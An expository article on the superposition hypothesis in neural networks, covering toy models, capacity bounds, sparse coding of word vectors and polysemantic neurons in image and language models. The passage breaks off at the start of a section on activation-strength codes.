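# Empirical evidence for superposition in neural networks, and why it was long lacking

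## What superposition claims and what would count as evidence

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, or dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the network gives these properties overlapping directions, which works because few of them occur together. The idea appealed to researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, because it explained why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

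Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its standard form and demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration, and they wrote of their own that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Few experiments tested the hypothesis in real networks for years afterwards.

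### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through its own nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. In an image classifier, a neuron might have a high activation when the picture contains a dog's snout and zero otherwise. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a list of d numbers, which marks a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. In the same way, the three numbers for red, green and blue light in a screen colour mark a point in a three-dimensional space.

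Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts that matter here. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and adds its own output to that sum. To use one particular earlier output, a layer has to extract it from the sum.

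A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", but the field has no agreed exact definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. If any function of the input counts, a mixture of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as either of them. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model has discovered that biologists have not. Elhage and colleagues lean towards the third definition, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property that most humans would recognise. This vagueness is a real weakness for a hypothesis about the number of features, because the choice of definition partly determines whether there are more features than dimensions.

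The hypothesis also assumes that features are directions in activation space. In a linear representation, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ, where xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. A direction need not run along an axis, so one feature can change many neurons at once, just as walking north-east changes both latitude and longitude. The best-known example of a feature as a direction comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

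Whether the axes of a model's activation space are special depends on the architecture. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get a model with identical outputs. An MLP layer does have special axes, one for each neuron, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

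### An observation and one explanation of it

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they collect the inputs that make a neuron fire, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it.

The hypothesis does imply the observation, or nearly so. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to make this argument. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 101 features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero component on at least one neuron, so assign each feature to one such neuron. At least two features then share a neuron, and that neuron's activation depends on both. The argument guarantees only one shared neuron, and it doesn't show that the two features are unrelated. With 10,000 features on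 the same 100 neurons, though, most features must share a neuron, with an average of 100 features per neuron.

The reverse inference fails. Take two neurons and two features, with the features at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons look polysemantic. Yet two features sit in two dimensions without any overlap, and turning the axes back recovers each of them perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use this case to argue that a definition should rest on the directions of features and leave neurons out of it. (Training can mix features in one neuron for other reasons too.)

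Their definition requires that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues had required only that there be too many feature directions for all of them to be linearly independent, which is always true when features outnumber dimensions. The decoder requirement excludes features packed so tightly that their values can't be recovered.

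### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case has three features and two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colour. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2). The three vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Applying a ReLU to the dot product of the activation vector and a colour's direction gives the readout for that colour.

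| Colours switched on | Red readout | Green readout | Blue readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is on, the two false readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. False readings of this kind are called interference. When red and green are both fully on, interference halves each reading. A faint colour can disappear entirely. With red fully on and green at 0.3, the green readout is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero. When all three are fully on, the vectors cancel and white maps to the same point as black, so no decoder can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that as long as at most two colours are on, every point still belongs to exactly one combination, so a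 more sophisticated procedure than a dot product could recover the true strengths.

How much interference this packing causes depends on how often features occur together. If each colour is on independently in 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any colour contain two or more. If each is on half the time, four in seven do. A feature that is absent from most inputs is called sparse, and sparsity keeps interference low enough for the packing to be useful.

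Shi and colleagues work out the tradeoff for an even smaller case, two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each is on with probability p and otherwise off. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both gives 2p², because the ReLU readout is wrong only when both are on. At p = 1%, the error is 0.0002 for storing both and 0.01 for storing one. Storing both gives the lower error until p reaches one half.

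### How many directions fit, and how many a layer can read

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold exponentially many in d if they may overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose each of m vectors has random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, so its length is 1. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²·exp(−dμ²/2). This bound is at most 1 for any m up to exp(dμ²/4), so some choice of signs keeps every pair within μ.

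The number of directions the formula guarantees depends heavily on the tolerance. In 4,096 dimensions it guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees only six, fewer than the 768 perpendicular axes the space already has. So "exponentially many" is true, but it requires either a wide layer or a generous tolerance. The Welch bound also limits how small the overlaps can be. For m vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((m−d)/(d(m−1))), or roughly 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For three vectors in a plane the bound is exactly 0.5, so the colour arrangement is the best possible.

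A network has to read features out as well as fit their directions in. Each neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum of activations, so a feature is most useful to the network if a weighted sum can pick it out. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (the activations are a sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a fixed linear readout recovers each feature's value), which earlier work often treated as the same claim. If k of the m features are active at once, in the worst case their overlaps all push the same way and the false signal reaches kμ, where μ is the overlap between directions. Keeping that signal below an error ε requires shrinking μ to ε/k. The number of dimensions required grows with 1/μ², so it grows with k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and linear readouts can reduce this number much. A nonlinear decoder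 needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

That guarantee covers every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for a given combination with high probability, because overlaps of random sign partly cancel. With 100,000 features, 20 of them active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions for a 1% failure rate, while the worst-case construction needs about 74,000. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap in the number of features that can be active at once, for a readout with a ReLU and a bias. With suitable directions in d dimensions, the readout can identify the active features when their number is of order d/log m for random combinations, but only of order √d when every combination has to work.

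These proofs concern random or purposely designed directions. They prove that a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn to do this in training.

### Storing features and computing them

A network might overload its dimensions in two different places. In bottleneck superposition, it stores existing features in a space too narrow to give each its own dimension, such as the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 model can distinguish the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary with a residual stream of 768 dimensions. This doesn't prove superposition, because the model might describe each token by a few hundred properties, such as its language, its part of speech, and whether it begins with a capital, and those would fit into 768 dimensions with no overlap. Representing one feature as a combination of others is called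 composition, and from outside it can look just like superposition.

In neuron superposition, a layer computes more new features than it has neurons. A feature such as "French and about law" should be on only when both parts are. Computing it requires a nonlinear function, because a weighted sum of "French" and "about law" rises when either is present. If a layer computes 1,000 such conjunctions with 500 neurons, some neurons must help compute more than one. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition when it has fewer neurons than output features.

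That such sharing is possible in principle is clear from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, who construct a single layer that computes the conjunction of every pair among m features, to within a small error. It needs a number of neurons that grows only like m to the power 2/3, logarithmic factors aside, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. There are limits, however. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas merely storing m features can take as few as log m neurons. (The limit applies to networks that must be able to carry out any task in a family, so it does not contradict the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which handles one fixed task.)

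Evidence for one kind of superposition therefore does not carry over to the other. Computing in superposition takes far more resources than storing, so a network could plausibly do a lot of storing in superposition and little computing. Polysemantic neurons, the observation that started the discussion, are also not direct evidence about the residual stream, because it has no neurons in the strict sense.

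### Four requirements for a real model

In a toy network the researcher chooses the features and can look up their directions in the weights. In a language model both are unknown. To support superposition there, an experiment, or several together, would have to show four things:

1. The layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. A linear readout can recover each of them.
3. The network itself uses them.
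4. The result beats what a control without superposition would give.

Counting features is hard because they can be combined. A plane with just two perpendicular features, A and B, also permits readouts of A + B, A − B and every other mixture, so a long list of readable properties does not by itself show superposition. The features on the list must also vary independently of each other. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) attempts to automate the count. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned list of directions, and uses the entropy of those entries to estimate how many neurons the layer would need to avoid all interference. The estimate agrees well with the true value in toy models, but in a language model it can be no better than the autoencoder's list.

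If the hypothesis is right, there is some reason to think that a correct list of features exists. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a long list and that inputs combine the features richly enough. They prove that any shorter list that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. The theorem cannot establish superposition because it assumes it, but it leads to testable predictions: features found with a small list should reappear in larger lists and in lists learned from different texts.

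When there are more features than dimensions, a linear readout cannot recover all the independent features perfectly. Shi and colleagues derive the minimum error for uncorrelated features of equal variance, which implies that a linear readout explains on average at most d/m of a feature's variance, or a tenth when there are ten times as many features as dimensions. A linear score followed by a threshold can still separate "on" from "off", as the ReLU did with the colours. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations to predict whether a feature is present, works this way. A feature may therefore be present even if a purely linear readout fits it poorly. The probe's direction can also differ from the feature's own. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular, so overlap between probes is a bad measure of overlap between features.

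A probe can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores, so its success doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and a successful probe supports only the lower levels. To support the higher ones, an experimenter has to remove the feature or add it artificially, then measure how the network's behaviour changes. Overlap between features makes the result harder to interpret. In the colour example, a push of one unit along red also lowers the green and blue readouts by half a unit each, so the experimenter has to show that the intended feature caused the change in behaviour.

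Finally, evidence for superposition needs a control. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) gives a good example in a small network that has to handle 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. Trained on the ordinary squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest, which requires no superposition. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The comparison also included a hand-built model without superposition that represents half the features exactly and adds a constant to the outputs of the others. Measuring the error on each feature separately was important, because an average over all 100 can hide which ones the network ignored. For a language model, nobody can write down the best possible alternative without superposition,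 so the control has to be cruder, such as the same measurement on a network with random weights or on randomly drawn directions. If those score just as well, the measurement has not detected superposition.

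## Word vectors that add up several meanings, 2016 to 2018

The earliest work that Elhage and colleagues knew of on superposition in artificial networks is about words with several meanings. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but programs that store words as vectors usually give it only one vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) claimed that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had, and that an algorithm can recover the parts.

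### One vector per word

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Words that appear near the same neighbours get similar vectors, on the old linguistic principle that a word's meaning can be inferred from its neighbours. Arora and colleagues took the English Wikipedia, about 3 billion tokens, and ignored every word that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, which left 68,430 words. They counted how often each pair of words occurred close together, then fitted a vector of 300 numbers to each word so that the vectors reproduced the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible.

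Language models also start by looking up a stored vector for each token, but their later layers adjust it to the context. Word vectors have no later layers to do this, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and any trace of its two meanings has to be in that one vector.

For "tie", the claim is that v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃), where tie₁ is the clothing sense, tie₂ the drawn match and tie₃ the act of fastening. Nobody can check this directly, because Wikipedia doesn't label each "tie" with its sense and there are no vectors for the individual senses.

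### Merging two words on purpose

Arora and colleagues therefore created artificial ambiguous words. They picked two words at random, such as "lamp" and "treaty", and counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word. They deleted the two old vectors, kept all the others fixed and computed a vector for the new word. Because the vectors for the two "senses" were already known, the claim could be shown to be false.

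It held up well for 100 such words. The new vector lay close to the plane through the two old ones, with an average cosine of 0.97 (standard deviation 0.02). A cosine of 1 would put it exactly in the plane, and a random direction in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1. The rarer word's weight decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio (correlation −0.67).

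The logarithm matters a great deal. If "lamp" were 100 times as common as "treaty", a plain average over occurrences would give "treaty" a weight of about 1%, and noise would bury it. Arora and colleagues explain why this doesn't happen with a simplified model, in which the dot product of two word vectors equals the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts. Take "shade", and suppose it occurs near "lamp" but never near "treaty". After the merger it occurs near the new word exactly as often as it did near "lamp". The new word is more common than "lamp" was, however, by a factor of 1 + r, where r is the frequency of the rarer word divided by that of the commoner one. The target for the dot product with "shade" therefore drops by log(1 + r). For the neighbours of "treaty" it drops by log(1 + 1/r). The vector that best fits all the new targets is approximately

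(1 − c₁ log(1 + r)) v(lamp) + (1 − c₂ log(1 + 1/r)) v(treaty),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that depend on the words. At r = 1/100 the two logarithms are 0.01 and 4.6, so "treaty" keeps a positive weight as long as c₂ is below about 0.22.

This derivation also makes the result less surprising. With all other vectors fixed, finding the new vector in the simplified model is a weighted linear regression, and the solutions for the two original words nearly add up to it because those words share almost no neighbours. Random pairs of words meet that condition, but the senses of a real word often share neighbours, as with painting a wall and painting a mural.

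The merging test supports addition, which is only one part of superposition. A space with 300 perpendicular features, which don't overlap, could also hold the sum of two word vectors. To show superposition, Arora and colleagues had to find the components of the word vectors and count them.

### Sparse coding

Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring all words to share one list of parts. Their model treats a text as a slow walk through topics, or "discourses". Each discourse is a direction c in the same space as the word vectors, and during that discourse word w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)). A clothing discourse makes both "trousers" and "tie" likely, so its direction can stand in for the missing vector of tie₁.

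The method for finding such a list is sparse coding, which neuroscience and image processing already used. Given the word vectors, it looks for m directions A₁, …, Aₘ, called atoms, and for coefficients α such that

v(w) = α(w,1)A₁ + α(w,2)A₂ + … + α(w,m)Aₘ + η(w).

At most k of the coefficients may differ from zero for any one word. The leftover η(w) is an error term, and the aim is to make the sum of its squared lengths over all words as small as possible. The full list of atoms is the dictionary. Arora and colleagues used an algorithm called k-SVD, which alternates between two easier problems:

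1. Start with m randomly picked word vectors as the atoms.
2. Keep the atoms fixed, and for each word look for up to k atoms, with coefficients, that come close to its vector.
3. Keep each word's choice of atoms, and adjust the atoms and coefficients to reduce the error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The procedure can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one, and a different random start can lead to a different dictionary. (Sparse autoencoders, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a commercial language model, approximate the same kind of decomposition with a trained network.)

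Arora and colleagues set m to 2,000 and k to 5, for about 60,000 vectors of 300 dimensions. An atom therefore serves up to 150 words on average, which forces "tie" to share its clothing part with "skirt" and "waistcoat". They merged the results of five runs and threw out atoms that meant nothing, such as one close to the user names of Wikipedia editors. That left 2,095 "atoms of discourse". To see what an atom is about, one looks at the words nearest to it. The five atoms for "tie" were these:

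| Nearest words | Likely connection with "tie" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league | sport |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical | unclear |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | none |

For "tie", the clothing and drawn-match senses come out clearly, though sport takes up two atoms. Fastening, which Arora and colleagues had listed as a sense, has no obvious atom unless the one for cables counts. The opera atom is wrong, and they say that the last atom or two often are. The results for "bank" are worse. One atom covers finance and one covers rivers, but the other three centre on "believe" and "own", on South Asian place names and on the occult. Their wording became more careful over time. In the 2016 abstract they wrote that sparse coding can recover the senses, but in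 the abstract of the 2018 revision of *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* they claimed only that the vectors "approximately capture the senses".

### A line-up of word senses

To measure how well the atoms match real meanings, Arora and colleagues devised a test like a police line-up. It used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary database. Eight related words described each sense, including "handle", "wood" and "chop" for the tool sense of "axe". For each ambiguous word, the algorithm received 20 senses and had to pick out the genuine ones. On average, three or four were genuine, and the rest came from other words.

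When the algorithm picked four senses per word, 63% of its picks were right and it found 70% of the genuine senses. Random picks would score about 18% and 20%. Ten graduate students took the same test, with 20 words each. Native English speakers were right in 85% of their picks and found 79% of the senses, while non-native speakers scored 74% and 54%. With two picks per word, the algorithm was right in 76% of its picks and found 50% of the senses, about the level of the non-native speakers.

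These scores are weaker evidence about the atoms than they seem. The algorithm ranked each sense by adding two similarities, one between the sense's eight words and an atom, and the other between those eight words and the ambiguous word's ordinary vector. "River" is close to "bank" even without any decomposition, and the decoys came from random other words, so the ordinary vectors could account for part of the success. The algorithm also used atoms for inflected forms such as "ties" and "tied", so it didn't recover all the senses from a single vector.

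The result also held for other ways of making word vectors. With three picks per word, switching to GloVe, another common method, lowered both measures by less than one percentage point, and switching to a version of word2vec lowered them by at most five points.

### Faces and photo captions

Word vectors come from shallow models. Gabriel Goh's *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016) extended the idea to deeper networks made of an encoder, which compresses the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns this vector into the output. Researchers already knew that directions in such vectors could have a meaning. In a network for faces, they could average the vectors of several smiling people and add the result to the vector of another face, and the decoder would draw that face with a smile. Goh also supposed that the whole vector is a sum of a few such directions from a long list, much as a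 photo has a few tags out of thousands of possible ones.

Goh ran k-SVD on the vectors of two existing networks. The first reproduced portraits. Its atoms corresponded to features such as head angle, facial hair and lighting, and adding an atom to a portrait's vector changed the decoder's picture accordingly. The second, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photos. It captioned a photo of Lego figures and a keyboard "a group of four different types of computer equipment". Goh's decomposition of the photo's vector contained a keyboard atom and, unexpectedly, a skateboarder atom. The encoder had apparently represented the figures as skateboarders, and the decoder had left them out of the caption.

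In the face experiments, unlike the work on word vectors, adding an atom changes the behaviour of a later part of the network, which is some evidence that the decoder uses these directions. It is weak evidence for a long list of them, because the smile direction has the same effect and was found without sparse coding. Goh also picked the examples by hand and didn't compare them with random directions. The caption network didn't always respond as the tagging idea would suggest. An atom for statues, combined with one for snowboarding, gave "a statue of a man riding a horse", and another atom turned aeroplanes into knives for reasons Goh couldn't explain. He left open whether sparse coding describes how the data "is really represented" or merely approximates it.

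### Seven atoms for every dimension

The dictionary for word vectors has 2,095 atoms in 300 dimensions, which looks like superposition on a large scale. The random-sign argument shows that 300 dimensions can hold 2,000 directions with no overlap above about 0.32. But Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms themselves, and a good fit can't justify the choice, because a longer dictionary never makes the best possible fit worse. With 60,000 atoms, each word could be its own atom and the error would be zero.

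They stopped near 2,000 atoms because about two-thirds of the atoms in one run had near-duplicates in the others, and merging several runs gave a dictionary of roughly the same size. The coefficients were also almost always positive, although the algorithm allows negative ones, which fits the idea that a word accumulates the contexts in which people use it. Both findings suggest that the dictionary reflects real structure in the vectors, but that structure could be simpler than superposition. Words come in clusters, such as the vocabulary of cell biology or of horse racing, and an algorithm that places atoms at the centres of dense clusters would find many of the same clusters on every run.

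The atoms may also be combinations of fewer features. Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding again, this time to the atoms, and expressed each as a sum of at most two of 200 "meta-atoms". The biochemistry atom, for example, was roughly biology plus chemistry. If the meta-atoms described every atom exactly, the atoms would fit into 200 dimensions, fewer than the 300 available, and superposition would be unnecessary. But the description is only approximate, so the atoms may well contain more than the meta-atoms capture.

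The evidence is weaker on the other requirements. The algorithm finds a word's atoms by searching for a good combination, and finding one doesn't show that a fixed linear readout could detect each atom. The merging test has a known answer, but it tests the addition of two vectors, not the number of atoms in the dictionary. A control for that number would be to run the same decomposition on artificial vectors with a similar overall spread and no hidden list of parts, then compare how stable and readable the atoms are.

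Stability and readability can make a dictionary useful even if its entries aren't the features that a network uses. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, split word vectors into sparse "concept atoms" and used them to predict people's brain activity. The atoms predicted it as well as the original vectors did and were much easier to interpret. The decomposition evidently kept the information that mattered for the task, which a dictionary can do even with the wrong number of entries.

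A word vector is also an entry in a table, with little computation behind it. Elhage and colleagues point out that its axes have no special status, so it contains no neurons in their sense. So even a perfect dictionary for word vectors could not explain why a neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and cars.

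## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and why they did not settle the question

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers who looked inside image classifiers and language models kept finding neurons that respond to things people wouldn't group together. These polysemantic neurons led to the superposition hypothesis. But several other mechanisms can also produce them, and before 2023 researchers had few ways to tell which one was responsible.

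### Looking at a neuron's strongest inputs

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running thousands of inputs through the network and looking at the few that activate the neuron most. This assumes that a single neuron is better to study than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs.

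Szegedy and colleagues picked out the images that activated each neuron most. They then drew random directions in the same activation space and picked out the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with each direction. The images for a random direction looked as similar to one another as the images for a neuron. One neuron's top images were digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction's were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than its individual neurons.

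If this were right, polysemantic neurons would need no special explanation. Each neuron would be one arbitrary axis among infinitely many, and there is no reason to expect an arbitrary axis to line up with a single concept. But the evidence consisted of rows of pictures, and a trained layer gives similar pictures similar activation vectors. The pictures that score highest along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another.

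*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) scored neurons instead of judging them by eye, measuring how well the areas where a neuron is active match the outlines of labelled objects, parts and colours. When the researchers randomly rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer, which preserves all the layer's information, interpretability fell significantly. Neurons therefore line up with human concepts better than random directions do, as expected of a privileged basis, which makes it more puzzling that one neuron can have several unrelated meanings.

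A neuron can also respond to very different pictures and still have one meaning. The output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to show such variants separately. For each neuron inside a network closely related to AlexNet, they searched 50,000 images for the 1,000 that activated it most and sorted these into clusters of similar images. They averaged 15 images from each cluster, then adjusted the pixels of that average step by step to increase the neuron's activation.

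In two layers near the output, many neurons looked like blends of different objects. The visualization of one neuron combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it best. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether such neurons are real mixtures, because their clusters might have been impure and two other visualization methods didn't settle the question. Their method could also hide variants of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, it produced a yellow dog both when it started from a photocopier and when it started from a truck.

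### Two attempts to count

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, estimated how common the mixtures are. They studied a layer of 512 neurons in a network that recognizes scenes such as kitchens and stadiums. For each neuron, they marked the places in the test images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for a logical formula of up to ten labelled concepts that covered the same places. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but its longer formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields, so the neuron evidently detected sports grounds in general.

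Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones. One neuron detected vertical rails, but the image collection had no label for these, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks polysemantic. They found 28 neurons of this kind. If they had judged by the formulas alone, they would have counted 68 of the 128 neurons as polysemantic instead of 40.

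The formulas also fit the neurons poorly. Mu and Andreas divided the area that both the neuron and the formula covered by the area that either covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The average score was 0.059 for formulas with one concept and 0.099 for those with ten. Even the longest formulas left most of the area unmatched, and the 31% figure depends on how people interpreted them.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did a comparable study of a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and found the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then described every pattern that occurred in at least three of each neuron's 25 texts. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65%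 and 80% of the texts.

That average doesn't mean 3.6 unrelated features per neuron, because the patterns could overlap. One neuron's description was "military, ends with 'base' or 'bases'", and a sentence about bombers attacking Japanese bases fits both parts. Only one student looked at each neuron, and Geva and colleagues were testing whether neurons work like entries in a memory, each linking a pattern to a likely next word, not measuring polysemanticity. Single neurons were a limited guide to a layer's prediction. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's.

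### Cars among the dog detectors

The superposition hypothesis grew out of work on InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether the neuron was detecting something cats and cars share, such as a pair of eyes that resembles a pair of headlights, they generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape.

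Such neurons make it much harder to read a network's computation from its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Another part of InceptionV1 suggested why these neurons form. One neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. It combines features from the previous layers and responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this signal over several neurons that seem mainly to do other things, especially detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car neuron as one would expect.

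Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. The network has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so it has many dog neurons to spread the car signal over. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can recover which one was present.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an imaginary example of how a later layer could do this. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each of these things produces an activation of 1, and a car neuron in the next layer adds A and B and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5. A cat ear gives a sum of 1, so the car neuron does not fire. A car wheel activates both A and B, so the sum is 2 and the car neuron fires. A picture with a clock face and a dog nose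 also gives 2, so the car neuron fires by mistake. This kind of mistake is called interference, and it does little harm if such pictures are rare.

The car circuit is better evidence than a polysemantic neuron on its own because the network first separates cars from everything else and then mixes them with dogs. A polysemantic neuron alone would leave open the possibility that the network can't separate the two, perhaps because it detects them by similar steps. The circuit led Olah and colleagues to describe polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate".

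The circuit doesn't prove that the network put the car signal in the dog neurons deliberately. Olah and colleagues didn't count the features in that layer, so the layer may have had neurons to spare. They also didn't remove the car signal from those neurons to see whether the network stopped recognizing cars. They presented their general claims about features and circuits as speculative, and they believed their explanation for polysemantic neurons but had not tested it.

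### Features that don't line up with neurons

A layer can have fewer features than neurons and still not give each feature its own neuron. The earlier example, two perpendicular features turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, relied on negative activations, which a ReLU removes. If a feature active alone produces activations only along its own direction, that direction can have no negative components after a ReLU. Two such directions can be perpendicular only if they share no neurons.

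Directions that aren't perpendicular avoid this problem. Suppose a cat produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and a car produces (1, 0). The first neuron responds to both, so it looks polysemantic. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and a linear readout recovers each one exactly, even when both are present. The second neuron gives the cat signal, and subtracting the second from the first gives the car signal.

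Training could leave features in such an arrangement even though a nonlinear function on each neuron creates pressure towards one neuron per feature. This pressure is weak for sparse features because they rarely occur together, and random fluctuations during training could easily have a larger effect.

### Accidents at the start of training

A neuron can also come to respond to two features by accident. A network's weights are random before training, so some neuron will happen to respond slightly more strongly than the others to any given feature. Training can strengthen that response until the neuron specializes in the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two features, it may end up representing both while other neurons remain unused. Lecomte and colleagues proposed this explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026)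 cites their work as showing that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of neurons.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how common these accidents might be. If each of n features lands on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs. Reducing the expected number to one takes almost 5,000 neurons, or about 50 for every feature. (This is the birthday problem, in which a class of 23 pupils has an even chance of a shared birthday although there are 365 days to choose from.)

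The car circuit in InceptionV1 doesn't rule out that car and dog signals came to share neurons by accident of random initialization. Each layer starts with its own random weights, so even if one layer has a neuron that responds only to cars, its signal could still land on dog neurons in the next.

### Codes that use the strength of an activation

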